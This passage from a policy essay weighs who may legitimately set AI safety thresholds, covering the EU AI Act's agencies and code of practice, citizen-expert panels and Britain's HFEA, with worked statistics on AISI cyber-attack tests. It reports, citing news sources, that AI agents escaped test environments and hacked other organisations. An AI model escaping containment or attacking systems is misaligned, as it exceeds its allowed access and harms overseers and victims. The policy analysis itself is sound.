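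Christiano may have some sympathy with this. *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012), which he co-wrote with Jane Mansbridge and others, argues that one part of a political system can deliberate badly and still help the whole to deliberate well. But that essay is about the quality of discussion, so it doesn't settle what has to pass the acceptability test.

The system-wide reading has a loophole. A properly elected parliament could pass a one-sentence act letting a committee of AI scientists make any rule it likes about AI, for ever. If a democratic origin were enough, a single majority vote could turn a democracy into an epistocracy, at least for AI, and the result would pass the test. To close the loophole, defenders have to add that the legislature must limit the powers it delegates, keep the power to take them back, and be able to do so in practice.

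With those conditions, the system-wide reading seems the better one. Under the stricter reading, people with equal votes couldn't hire someone whose judgment they wanted to rely on, even if they chose to do so as equals. The choice of reading still matters for an agency that decides for itself how much risk is tolerable. Such an agency acts illegitimately on the stricter reading, but not on the system-wide reading if parliament could realistically revoke its mandate at any time. An AI safety agency would therefore need to show who gave it each of its powers and who can correct it.

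### Who authorises whom under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed case of delegation for frontier models.

| Who decides | How they got there | What they may do about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament and Council | Direct election; ministers of the member governments | Enact and amend the Act |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Governments nominate commissioners and Parliament approves them | Demand information, evaluate the model, restrict or withdraw it, fine the company |
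| Scientific panel | The Commission selects independent experts | Advise, and alert the AI Office to a risk |
| Drafters of the code of practice | The AI Office appointed independent experts | Write a voluntary code for showing compliance |
| The company | Its owners choose its management | Decide how to comply, subject to the Commission's review |

Parliament and Council enacted the AI Act on 13 June 2024 (European Commission, 2025), but the Commission's powers to enforce it against makers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026). *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, part of the Commission's implementing rules, defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency. Parliament can dismiss the commissioners as a group, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the Commission's fines. But normally only the Commission, not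 Parliament, can propose amendments to the Act, so voters who want a stricter law have to persuade the body that enforces it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers fall short, the office can evaluate the model itself. In December, citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January over AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only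 that the Commission had asked both companies for information.

The scientific panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms, with no more than three from any country, according to the European Commission. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. At least 31 members, a simple majority, must vote for the alert. Under *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the AI Office must then process the alert within two weeks but may close the matter without taking any measures, so the panel can't make the Commission act.

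The AI Act's scientific panel has some influence even without issuing an alert. After a special meeting in October on loss of control, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The EU AI Act sets general duties for the makers of the most capable models, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and a code of practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with many stakeholders, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing is voluntary and doesn't exempt a company from the Act. A company that follows the code can readily use it to show that it complies,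 while a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own measures are adequate. The code is therefore more than advice, although breaking it isn't in itself a breach of law.

Even the code leaves much open. One of its commitments covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and 15 months after the code was published, the European Commission was still working out how to interpret that commitment in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). More importantly, under the code as published in 2025, each signatory defines its own risk tiers and justifies which ones it will accept. The Commission can challenge these choices, but neither an elected body nor the experts who drafted the code have said how often a dangerous model may pass a hacking test. The company proposes that number first, much as it does under California's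 SB 53.

### Vague statutes

Legislators often write vaguely because they can't agree or want someone else to take the blame. The agency then has to make the choices that Christiano reserves for citizens. Suppose a statute tells an agency to keep the risk to hospitals "acceptable", and a model breaks into the simulated network half the time. If the agency takes "acceptable" to mean at most a 5 per cent chance that such a model passes the ten-attempt test, it has to set N at 1. If it takes the word to mean at most 20 per cent, it can set N at 3, which gives the model about a 17 per cent chance of passing. The statute, the networks and the agency's technical skill are the same in both cases, so the difference in N comes from how much risk the agency accepts.

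Unver makes this objection to the AI Act in *From Technocracy to Democracy*. His main example is the technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. A company that meets the official standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so the committees that write them end up deciding what level of risk or unfairness is acceptable. Industry and technical experts dominate the committees, and civil society groups often lack the money and expertise to take part. Unver argues from earlier scholarship and doesn't measure who got their way in any particular standard. He doesn't discuss the code for general-purpose models, but the objection is at least as strong there, since companies choose their own risk tiers.

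*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) summarises the tools American law has against vague delegation. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major significance. Courts stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of its statute in 2024. They also check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, which a judge can do without knowing whether the decision was right. The intelligible principle requirement is weaker than it sounds, because courts have long accepted phrases as loose as "the public interest". The rule about major questions might help more here, since a threshold that could keep an industry's best products off the market looks like a major question.

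Caputo is mainly interested in delegating to AI systems, and he suggests that a system could propose risk thresholds under clear guidance, with an accountable human making the final decision. A legislature could delegate to an agency in the same way. The agency would publish a table showing how likely a dangerous model is to pass at each value of N, and legislators would vote on which row to adopt.

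Legislatures can write precise laws. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Lawmakers prohibited the harm outright and left the Commission to explain how the ban works. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines remain open for comment until 8 January, so companies must obey the ban for more than a month before they see the final version. But it is easier to write a precise law against something almost everyone wants to forbid than to specify what chance of disaster is tolerable.

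### Regulators who depend on the companies

An agency can also drift towards the interests of the industry it regulates, which political scientists call capture. This can happen without bribery, because staff may hope for jobs in the industry, or hear from its engineers every day but never from hospital patients. They also depend on the companies for information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told reporters in November that Brussels had learned of some AI incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their AI agents were doing.

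Delegation can go badly wrong, as it did in aviation. The American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, and killed 346 people. Congress tightened the law on certification in December 2020. Defenders of delegation can cite that law as a case of an elected legislature correcting its agency, although critics can object that Congress acted only after two crashes.

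The EU has tried to protect its advisers from capture. Most members of the scientific panel work in academia, all serve in a personal capacity, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interests. The separate advisory forum of stakeholders elected two co-chairs in November, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These safeguards do less for the officials who make decisions, and they do nothing about the dependence on company data. Still, the AI Office questioned the largest developers within a month of getting its powers, which one would not expect from a captured regulator. It has had those powers for only four months, so it is too early to say much more.

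Defenders add that every alternative has the same weakness, since a self-standing expert body would also need the companies' data and an assembly would need somebody to brief it. That is true, but an agency deals with the same few firms for decades, so they have more time to influence it than they would have with an assembly that meets for a few months. However, a permanent agency can also build up its own laboratories and staff, and so depend less on the companies over time.

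### What public comments change

Elections come every few years and cover dozens of issues, so few votes will depend on the value of N. Governments usually try to make up for this by inviting the public to comment on their plans. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how three governments did this for AI. They chose countries in different regions whose governments had published the comments they received. For each, they examined how the government invited comments, what background material it supplied, how widely it publicized the invitation, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies.

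| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models whose inner parameters anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of those published | Individuals, 74% | Academia, 57.5% |

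That is roughly one submission for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians or 1 million Americans. The American notice contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and its final version six days after the consultation closed. The final version had the same structure and did not show what the comments had changed. Australia made more effort. As well as taking submissions, it held 12 meetings, with 549 attendances in all, and published a response that linked public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary group of expert advisers.

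Aaronson and Moreno placed each country on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide. All three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but they rated none "responsive". This seems a little harsh on Australia, whose officials explained how comments had led to the advisory group. The study can't show what the governments would have done without the comments, but it gives good reason to doubt that an open invitation will bring in people like the nurse. The public also seems to doubt that taking part would do her much good. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32 per cent of people in member countries think it likely that their government would adopt opinions from a public consultation.

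None of the three consultations concerned a binding safety rule, and comments can carry more weight when an agency is making one. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer the important ones, and a court can throw out the rule if they don't. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule on smoked whitefish because the Food and Drug Administration had not disclosed the science behind it or answered a comment that the required heating would make the fish impossible to sell. The comment mattered because a judge could insist on a reply, but it came from the fish industry, which could afford to go to court. A nurse can comment as easily as an AI company can, but she is much less likely to sue if the agency ignores her.

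### Rules where people expect to find them

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defends established institutions on different grounds. By "legitimacy" he means perceived legitimacy, which he argues good performance doesn't produce. Social media companies gave billions of people new ways to speak, and the public still asked who had put a few firms in charge of speech. Meta created an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its decisions on what users may post. Abiri thinks such a board can help justify how Meta moderates speech, but not why Meta should be the one to do it.

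Abiri concludes that AI rules should be made through institutions that the public already recognizes as having the authority to make law. For the state's own use of AI, that means statutes and agency rules. For private developers, it could mean industry codes supervised by a regulator, which is close to what the EU has done. Abiri adds that people must be able to understand the rules and to challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer who can change it. He thinks no single worldwide arrangement would win recognition everywhere.

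This is a reason to prefer a legislature and its agency to a new, unfamiliar body if the two have equally good moral claims. It can't show that the claims are equal, because people can recognise an authority that has no right to command them. Abiri himself cites a study of Chinese respondents by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in which putting a policy into legal form made it seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship and the law came without guaranteed rights or independent courts.

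It is also unclear how much public recognition legislatures still have to pass on to agencies. In the OECD's 2024 survey, which Aaronson and Moreno also cite, 39 per cent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government. But people can distrust their government without denying parliament's right to make law, and many who despise the politicians in office would still not expect binding orders from anyone else.

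Abiri leaves room for citizens' assemblies, provided recognised institutions must respond to them. For example, an assembly could recommend an N of 2, and parliament or its agency would have to adopt that number or explain publicly why it chose another.

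## The case for mixed panels and divided tasks

If parliament can reject an assembly's recommendation as long as it explains why, citizens chosen by lot still don't decide anything. A mixed panel would give them a share of the binding decision, alongside people who know how to test a model. The nurse knows how few people look after her hospital's network at weekends, and an engineer can tell her how often an N of 0 would halt models that hardly ever succeed. They could exchange this knowledge as witness and adviser without sharing any power, but advice is easy to ignore, and they would have more reason to listen if they needed each other's votes.

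### Three ways to share the decision

Experts and citizens could share the work of setting the hypothetical hacking rule in at least three ways. In each, a legislature creates the arrangement and can repeal the resulting rule, and a court can strike the rule down if it goes beyond what the law allows.

| Design | Who decides how much danger to accept | Who builds the test and sets N | Who can overrule whom |
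|---|---|---|---|
| Joint vote | The whole panel | The whole panel | Whichever group has more votes can overrule the other |
| Divided tasks | Citizens | Experts, within the citizens' limit | Citizens can change their limit or send the test back; experts cannot change the limit |
| Proposal and veto | Experts | Experts | Citizens can block N but cannot replace it; experts cannot override the block |

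Suppose eight citizens and seven experts vote together. If all the citizens want N set at 1 and all the experts want 3, the panel adopts 1. If one of the citizens' seats went to an expert instead, the panel would adopt 3. Members would rarely split so neatly, but whoever allots the seats could easily have more influence on N than anyone who argues about it. The law could require a majority within each group, but then each group could block the other.

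Under divided tasks, the citizens might again allow a model that succeeds in half of its break-in attempts at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. With ten attempts, N then has to be 1. The experts notice that a much weaker model, which succeeds in one attempt in ten, would fail this test 26 per cent of the time. They can make an improvement that few citizens would have found by themselves, which is to run 20 attempts and set N at 5. The dangerous model then passes about 2 per cent of the time, which is still within the limit, and the weaker model fails only about 1 per cent of the time.

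The experts have assumed, however, that halting the weaker model is a mistake. When the citizens review the result, they may reply that one successful attack in ten is already too dangerous for a hospital. They may also think that an N of 5 is too high. They can't change N to 4 directly, but they can lower their limit from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, which forces N down to 4. Everyone can then see that the citizens have changed their minds about the danger and that the experts' arithmetic still holds. If the citizens keep sending the test back, the legislature has to settle the dispute.

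A veto is harder to value because the power it gives citizens depends largely on what happens if they use it, which somebody else has decided. Suppose the experts propose an N of 3 and the citizens would prefer 1. If a veto leaves companies free to release anything they like, the citizens will probably accept 3, and might even accept 6, because a weak limit is better than none. If a veto keeps the model off the market, they can hold out for 1. The experts will know which of these applies when they write their proposal.

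### Values before an incident and review after it

A 2026 proposal on citizens' assemblies and AI would divide the work further, into four jobs. An assembly would state what society values and how much risk it will accept for those values. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because the work is urgent, requires expertise, and involves details that could create new dangers if shared with an assembly. Officials would choose the emergency response, within limits an assembly had set in advance. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether the institutions had acted legitimately.

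Suppose a citizens' assembly has agreed that officials may suspend a model for up to 72 hours, but may not shut down everything the company runs. If a model starts attacking a hospital at night, engineers can trace the attack and an official can suspend the model without first convening the assembly. An assembly later reviews whether she kept to the limits.

The proposal cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate as evidence that assemblies can apply values to collective goals. The example fits only partly, because the convention's members started with an emissions target and worked out policies to meet it, which is closer to choosing means than to deciding how much danger to accept. Details of an attack that are too dangerous to share while it is happening may also still be too dangerous at the review six months later, in which case the assembly would have to rely on a summary from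 the people it is reviewing. An independent expert with full access could check the summary, but the assembly would then have to trust the expert.

### Seats for seven kinds of expertise

Other designs share power among organised groups. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) object to "expertocracy", in which technical experts decide and everyone else is consulted only symbolically. They recognise seven kinds of expertise, held by technical practitioners, academic researchers, democratic representatives, civil society organisations, industry, affected communities and international partners.

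Under their framework, the groups' power grows with the risk. Public comments and hearings may be enough for low-risk uses of AI, while medium-risk uses call for citizen panels and stakeholder workshops. For high-risk uses, stakeholder groups would share in binding decisions, with vetoes and a right of appeal. The framework mainly addresses harm to democracy, so the first compulsory assessments would cover uses such as automated political advertising and chatbots aimed at voters. Safety committees could order a company to redesign such a system or shut it down.

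The committees would use an "Incident Severity Score". In its simplest form, the score is a weighted average of four ratings from 0 to 1, for the incident's impact, how easily somebody could exploit it, how easily it could spread and how many people it exposes. Stakeholders choose the weights. If the ratings are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, equal weights give a score of 0.5, while a hospital that puts 0.7 on impact and 0.1 on each of the others gets 0.74. If the law required action above 0.6, the choice of weights would determine whether this incident met the threshold, even if everyone agreed on the ratings.

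This helps show where people disagree, but somebody still has to decide whose weights count. The nurse has no seat unless an organisation gives her one. A hospital association would speak for her employer and a union for its members, and N may matter little to either. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that they have no clear method for identifying community representatives or establishing their legitimacy, and that their way of combining weights may overlook strategic manipulation.

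Defenders of stakeholder seats can reply that organisations know things that individuals don't, and can pay someone to read a 200-page test report. That is a good reason to let organisations give evidence and question the experts, but a weaker reason to give them votes, which could go to citizens chosen by lottery instead. Treating what affected communities bring as another kind of expertise also seems a mistake, because their main claim to a vote is their exposure to the danger.

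### A regulator with a lay majority

Lay people and professionals have made binding decisions together for more than 30 years at Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics and research on human embryos. The science is difficult, and people disagree deeply about the morality.

Parliament settled some of the moral questions itself. According to Montgomery's *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, the government introduced the 1990 bill with two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and one allowing it under licence, and mostly let members vote as they wished. Members chose licensing, but the Act banned a few things outright, such as keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, an early structure that forms at about 14 days. Montgomery argues that the Act mostly set up a forum for debating the remaining questions instead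 of answering them.

The forum has real power. Under the Act, nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Authority. The Authority can also issue directions that clinics must obey. A clinic that ignores one can lose its licence, and in some cases commits a crime.

*Schedule 1 The Authority* of the Act bars doctors, and anyone who has worked with embryos or funded research on them, from serving as chair or deputy chair. At least a third of the other members, but fewer than half, must come from these professional groups. In 1992 the Authority had a chair, a deputy and 19 other members, so the law required 7 to 9 professionals and 12 to 14 lay people, including the chair and deputy. A nurse who had never worked with embryos would count as lay, since the medical rule covers only registered doctors. Parliament later applied a similar idea to the regulator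 of human tissue. As enacted, *Schedule 2 The human tissue authority* required at least half the members to have no professional interest in the field.

Ministers appoint these lay members rather than choosing them by lottery. Hansard (1992), the record of parliamentary debates, contains a complaint that the HFEA included an actress and a Bank of England official but no lay moral philosopher. Julia Chain, who became chair in 2021, had more than 30 years' experience in legal and managerial roles, according to HFEA's *Meet our Authority members*. So the HFEA is a precedent for giving lay people binding power, but not for choosing them at random.

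HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) set out the procedure. The Authority tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes by majority. If professionals outnumber lay members among those present, the chair may refuse to allow a vote. A Licence Committee of up to seven people handles complex or controversial licences. Its members may not abstain, and if they tie, the applicant gets no licence. Scientific advisers can sit in on the private discussion if the committee's chair agrees, but they can't vote. If the committee rejects their advice, it must record its reasons and send them to the parties.

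An AI regulator built this way would have a chair from outside the industry, and companies would need a licence before releasing a frontier model. Lay members and engineers would vote on N together, while other engineers advised them. But the regulator could also copy a weakness in the HFEA protocol for the Licence Committee, which sets no minimum number of lay members and allows three people to hold a meeting. The members who meet to decide on a licence may therefore not have a lay majority, even if the main body does.

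Courts can correct the Authority when it breaks the law. In *M, R v HFEA* (2016), a couple challenged a committee's refusal to let them export their late daughter's frozen eggs to the United States for fertility treatment. The Court of Appeal ruled in their favour, and the Authority had to reconsider. The court reviewed whether the refusal was lawful and left the Authority to weigh the moral arguments.

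Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose*, a commentary from a British fertility and genetics charity, argues that the Authority has neither a democratic mandate nor ethical expertise. The claim about its mandate seems too strong, because Parliament gave the Authority its task and can take it back. The claim about expertise matters only if members say they are moral experts, and lay members don't need to. But the commentary is right that a minister's appointees have no obvious claim to speak for everyone on a moral question. Parliament may hear from the public more directly when it next revises the law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* describes research for the government on possible reforms, which includes extensive public deliberation.

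### Whether lay members follow the experts

A lay majority achieves little if its members agree with whoever sounds most knowledgeable. There is little evidence on whether this happens at the HFEA. Edwards (2014), in *Methods of legitimation*, observed one of its deliberations and interviewed 13 members and staff of the HFEA and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, a professional body. The HFEA said it balanced competing reasons, but arguments about health and welfare prevailed. The American society filtered out arguments that challenged reproductive autonomy. Health arguments may favour doctors, who know most about health, but lay people care about health too, so we can't tell from the interviews whether lay members changed any decisions.

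Outside observers disagree about whether the Authority favours scientists. One commentary from Progress Educational Trust complains that scientists often talk about the regulator as "us". Another from the trust notes that formally restrictive rules and heavy consultation have also produced results that scientists dislike, which is at least some reason to doubt that scientists always get the results they want.

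Research on other health committees is more worrying. *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection during clinical guideline development* describes a committee on the care of very sick babies, whose lay members were mostly family carers. The professionals questioned one another but rarely asked the lay members for their opinions, partly because they thought a family's priorities might differ from the baby's interests. In *(Re)defining legitimacy in Canadian drug assessment policy?*, one technical member of a drug committee said the lay members' role was "actually to legitimize a liberal democratic process". Others described a larger role, such as making sure the committee took account of patients' values.

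People with professional training can also defer to others. *Decision-making and evidence use during the process of prenatal record review* looked at five Canadian committees that revised the records used in pregnancy care. All five reached consensus through informal discussion. One participant said the loudest speaker tended to prevail, and another, from a different committee, said a small elite of obstetricians and other doctors made most of the changes. Citizens without technical training may well defer to AI engineers in a similar way.

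A larger lay majority can make it slightly harder for experts to control a panel's decisions. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* cites World Health Organization guidance that ethics committees should have enough lay members to influence decisions. If the professionals on a 21-member body all agree, they need two lay votes to win when there are nine of them and four when there are seven. On the panel of eight citizens and seven experts, united experts need only one citizen to defer to them.

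The HFEA's other rules probably do more. Licence Committee members can't abstain, so a lay member can't leave a hard question to the doctors by staying silent, although she can still copy their votes. Scientific advisers without a vote also have to persuade people who have one. Dividing the tasks goes further, because the citizens choose their limit before any expert proposes an N. Some deference is still sensible. The nurse should usually believe the engineer about how often a model broke in, and she goes wrong only if she lets him tell her how much danger to accept.

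### Vetoes and the existing state of affairs

Every extra veto makes change harder. If seven stakeholder groups each had a 10 per cent chance of blocking a proposed rule, and they decided independently, the rule would pass only 48 per cent of the time. Under the HFEA rules for the Licence Committee, a tied vote leaves things as they were, because it defeats a proposal to revoke a licence as well as an application for one.

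This can hold back useful technology. British law permits two techniques for preventing the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease. A commentary from Progress Educational Trust criticises the requirement that both Houses of Parliament approve the gene-editing method CRISPR as a third, even though its purpose is already lawful. The default in embryo research is a ban with exceptions, whereas most frontier AI regulation permits release by default. A veto over new AI rules would therefore protect the companies more often than the public.

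Lawmakers can choose which number applies during a deadlock. They could apply the stricter of the old and new numbers while experts and citizens disagree about N, and have the legislature decide after a second veto. That favours caution, but companies would have reason to complain if disputes dragged on. Lawmakers could also choose the looser number. Either way, elected politicians would have openly decided who is worse off during a deadlock. An expiry date on every test would also help, because a test written for last year's attacks may miss this year's.

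### Who says which questions are technical

Someone also has to decide which tasks go to which group. Whether the safety filters stay on during the test may seem like a technical setting to an engineer, but the nurse may think it decides how exposed her hospital is to a criminal who has switched them off. Whoever labels the question decides which group answers it. Even people who already serve on mixed bodies can find the boundary hard to locate. Humphreys (2012), in *The Work of Phase I Ethics Committees*, notes earlier findings that members of research ethics committees are unclear about the extent of their roles.

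A joint vote avoids this problem, because the panel answers every question together, and this may be its best feature. Supporters of divided tasks can reply that the citizens' review should include a right to claim any question the experts have answered. The experts would state their objection in writing, and the citizens would have to record why they rejected it, much as the HFEA's Licence Committee does with its advisers. Citizens might then claim too much and spoil a good test. But the objection would be on record, and the legislature could step in. It would be harder to notice experts quietly treating a choice about danger as a detail of the test. (How far the two kinds of question can come apart at all is a separate matter.)

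### Does mixing pass the acceptability test?

Whether a mixed panel is legitimate depends on what its experts are entitled to decide. Suppose the panel of eight citizens and seven experts is drawn from a country of 250 million adults, 10,000 of whom know enough to fill an expert seat. If everyone in each group has an equal chance of selection, an expert is about 22,000 times as likely as anyone else to get a vote on how much danger to accept. That is a much larger advantage than Mill's extra votes would have given the educated. The only reason for it is that experts supposedly judge better, and the nurse can dispute that when the question is about danger. The citizens' majority doesn't answer her objection, because the experts decide if the citizens split four to four.

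A joint vote has the main weakness of an expert body. It also has a weakness of a citizens' body, since most of the people deciding how a test should work can't judge one. The mixed panel might still be legitimate if only the political system as a whole has to be acceptable, because a legislature created the panel and can abolish it. The HFEA is probably legitimate on this basis. But so is an ordinary agency, so the case for a mixed panel would then depend on whether it makes better decisions.

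A veto improves on pure expert rule because citizens can at least refuse. But the experts still choose the number citizens vote on, so they keep much of the power the nurse objects to.

Dividing the tasks works better than leaving everything to either group alone. The experts' power depends on the claim that they can build tests and calculate N, and outsiders can check that claim by repeating the work. No one has to accept that an engineer is wiser than a nurse about how much danger a hospital should face. The arrangement should also produce fewer technical mistakes than an assembly that writes the whole rule, which counts in its favour on Estlund's theory. But it keeps the assembly's other problems, including unrepresentative volunteers and slanted briefings. Experts who both explain the danger to the citizens and turn the citizens' limit into a test could steer both halves of the decision,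 so a legislature that adopted this design should give those two jobs to different people.

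## How much of a safety rule is a technical question

Dividing the tasks only works if someone can tell the technical questions from the rest. Some defenders of expert rule doubt that anyone can. They think only experts can judge a safety rule at all, because nobody can say how many successful attacks are too many without understanding what an attack involves. They are right that the nurse can't pick a sensible N for a test she has never heard of, but much of the rule is still undecided after an engineer has explained the test and its results to her.

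### The rule applied to real models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", closely resembles the test in the invented rule. The model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It starts without any login details and has to complete 32 steps, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

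AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The invented rule halts a model that succeeds more than N times.

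| Result | Successes in 10 | N = 2 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 | Halted | Released |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 | Released | Released |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 | Halted | Halted |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 | Halted | Released |

If N is 2, GPT-5.5 goes on sale after its first result and is withdrawn after its second because of one extra success.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed in the long run. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the interval is about 7 to 65 per cent. A model with a true rate of 7 per cent would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 such tests, and one with a true rate of 65 per cent would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely. For 6 successes in 10,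 the interval is 26 to 88 per cent.

The two intervals overlap substantially. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their scores would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The scores of 3 and 6 are therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better, though it probably was, since it also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before.

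A statistician can also work out how often each N would let a model through.

| True success rate | Chance of release, N = 2 | Chance of release, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 95% |
| 60% | 1% | 37% |

More attempts would narrow the interval, to between 21 and 40 per cent with 30 successes in 100. They needn't be expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length run at roughly $85 for two earlier Anthropic models, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500 at that price.

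All of this is technical work, and citizens should not vote on it. But no one can calculate whether it is worse to release a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time or to halt one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

### When to halt

The simplest way to make that choice is to compare two costs. Suppose that releasing a model leads to a harm of size H with probability p. Halting it costs C, which includes the company's lost sales and whatever patients, scientists and other users lose by waiting. The expected harm from release is p × H, the average over many such releases. Halting is better when

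p × H > C,

and dividing both sides by H gives the threshold probability:

p > C / H.

If a delay costs $50 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the regulator should halt the model when the probability of harm exceeds 5 per cent.

Somebody has to estimate how likely real harm is, given the model's score. A model that finishes the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts doesn't have a 30 per cent chance of shutting down a hospital, because criminals would first have to get hold of it, get round its safety filters and find a network as weakly defended as the simulated one.

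The figures in this example are invented. Two engineers and the nurse have seen the result of 3 in 10 and agree that delay costs $50 million. The first engineer thinks a tenth of the success rate carries over, so p is 3 per cent. The second trusts the filters less and thinks three tenths carry over, so p is 9 per cent. The nurse accepts the first engineer's estimate but thinks the harm is five times as bad as the engineers assume, because of the deaths and fear a hospital shutdown would cause.

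| | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Threshold (C / H) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 3% | $1 billion | $30 million | 5% | Release |
| Second engineer | 9% | $1 billion | $90 million | 5% | Halt |
| Nurse | 3% | $5 billion | $150 million | 1% | Halt |

The engineers disagree about a fact, so hiring people to attack the filters should bring their estimates closer together. The first engineer and the nurse agree about every fact in the table, and no test of the model could settle their dispute.

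Each of them can also work backwards to an N, if they take the measured score as the true rate. The first engineer would halt a model when a tenth of its success rate exceeds 5 per cent, which means a success rate above 50 per cent and an N of 5. The second engineer's threshold is about 17 per cent and the nurse's is 10 per cent, so with ten attempts both want an N of 1. If these two outvoted the first engineer, they would seem to agree with each other. But if the filters turned out to be excellent, the second engineer should change his mind about N, whereas the nurse's estimate already assumed that they work fairly well. It therefore matters that a panel records its reasons along with its number.

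The formula assumes that halting the model prevents the harm entirely. If criminals will soon have another model that is equally good, halting this one might remove only half the risk, which would double the threshold to 10 per cent. How soon they will get one is a question for experts. In July AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

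### Choosing the formula

Instead of using this formula, a regulator could adopt a precautionary rule and halt any model that might plausibly cause a catastrophe until the developer shows that the danger is remote, whatever the losses from delay. The first engineer would then have to halt the model too. Even a milder form of caution would change his decision. If he used the top of the interval, 65 per cent, instead of the measured 30 per cent, his probability of harm would rise to 6.5 per cent, which is above his threshold.

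The formula treats a certain loss of $50 million as being as bad as a 5 per cent chance of losing $1 billion. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, which is why they buy insurance. The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them, so a large enough profit for the company can outweigh a danger to the hospital's patients. It also needs a value for p, which may be little better than a guess. And while a company that halts a model can still release it next month, some mistakes can't be undone, such as releasing an open-weight model that people have since copied.

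Precaution can also cause harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries risks, so the principle forbids them all. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also help the hospital find and fix the weakness, and patients may suffer if that help comes late. A sensible precautionary rule therefore has to specify which harms are most important to avoid.

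It can't be an engineering question which of these rules is right, since an engineer who has measured everything correctly could defend either.

 

### Values inside the test

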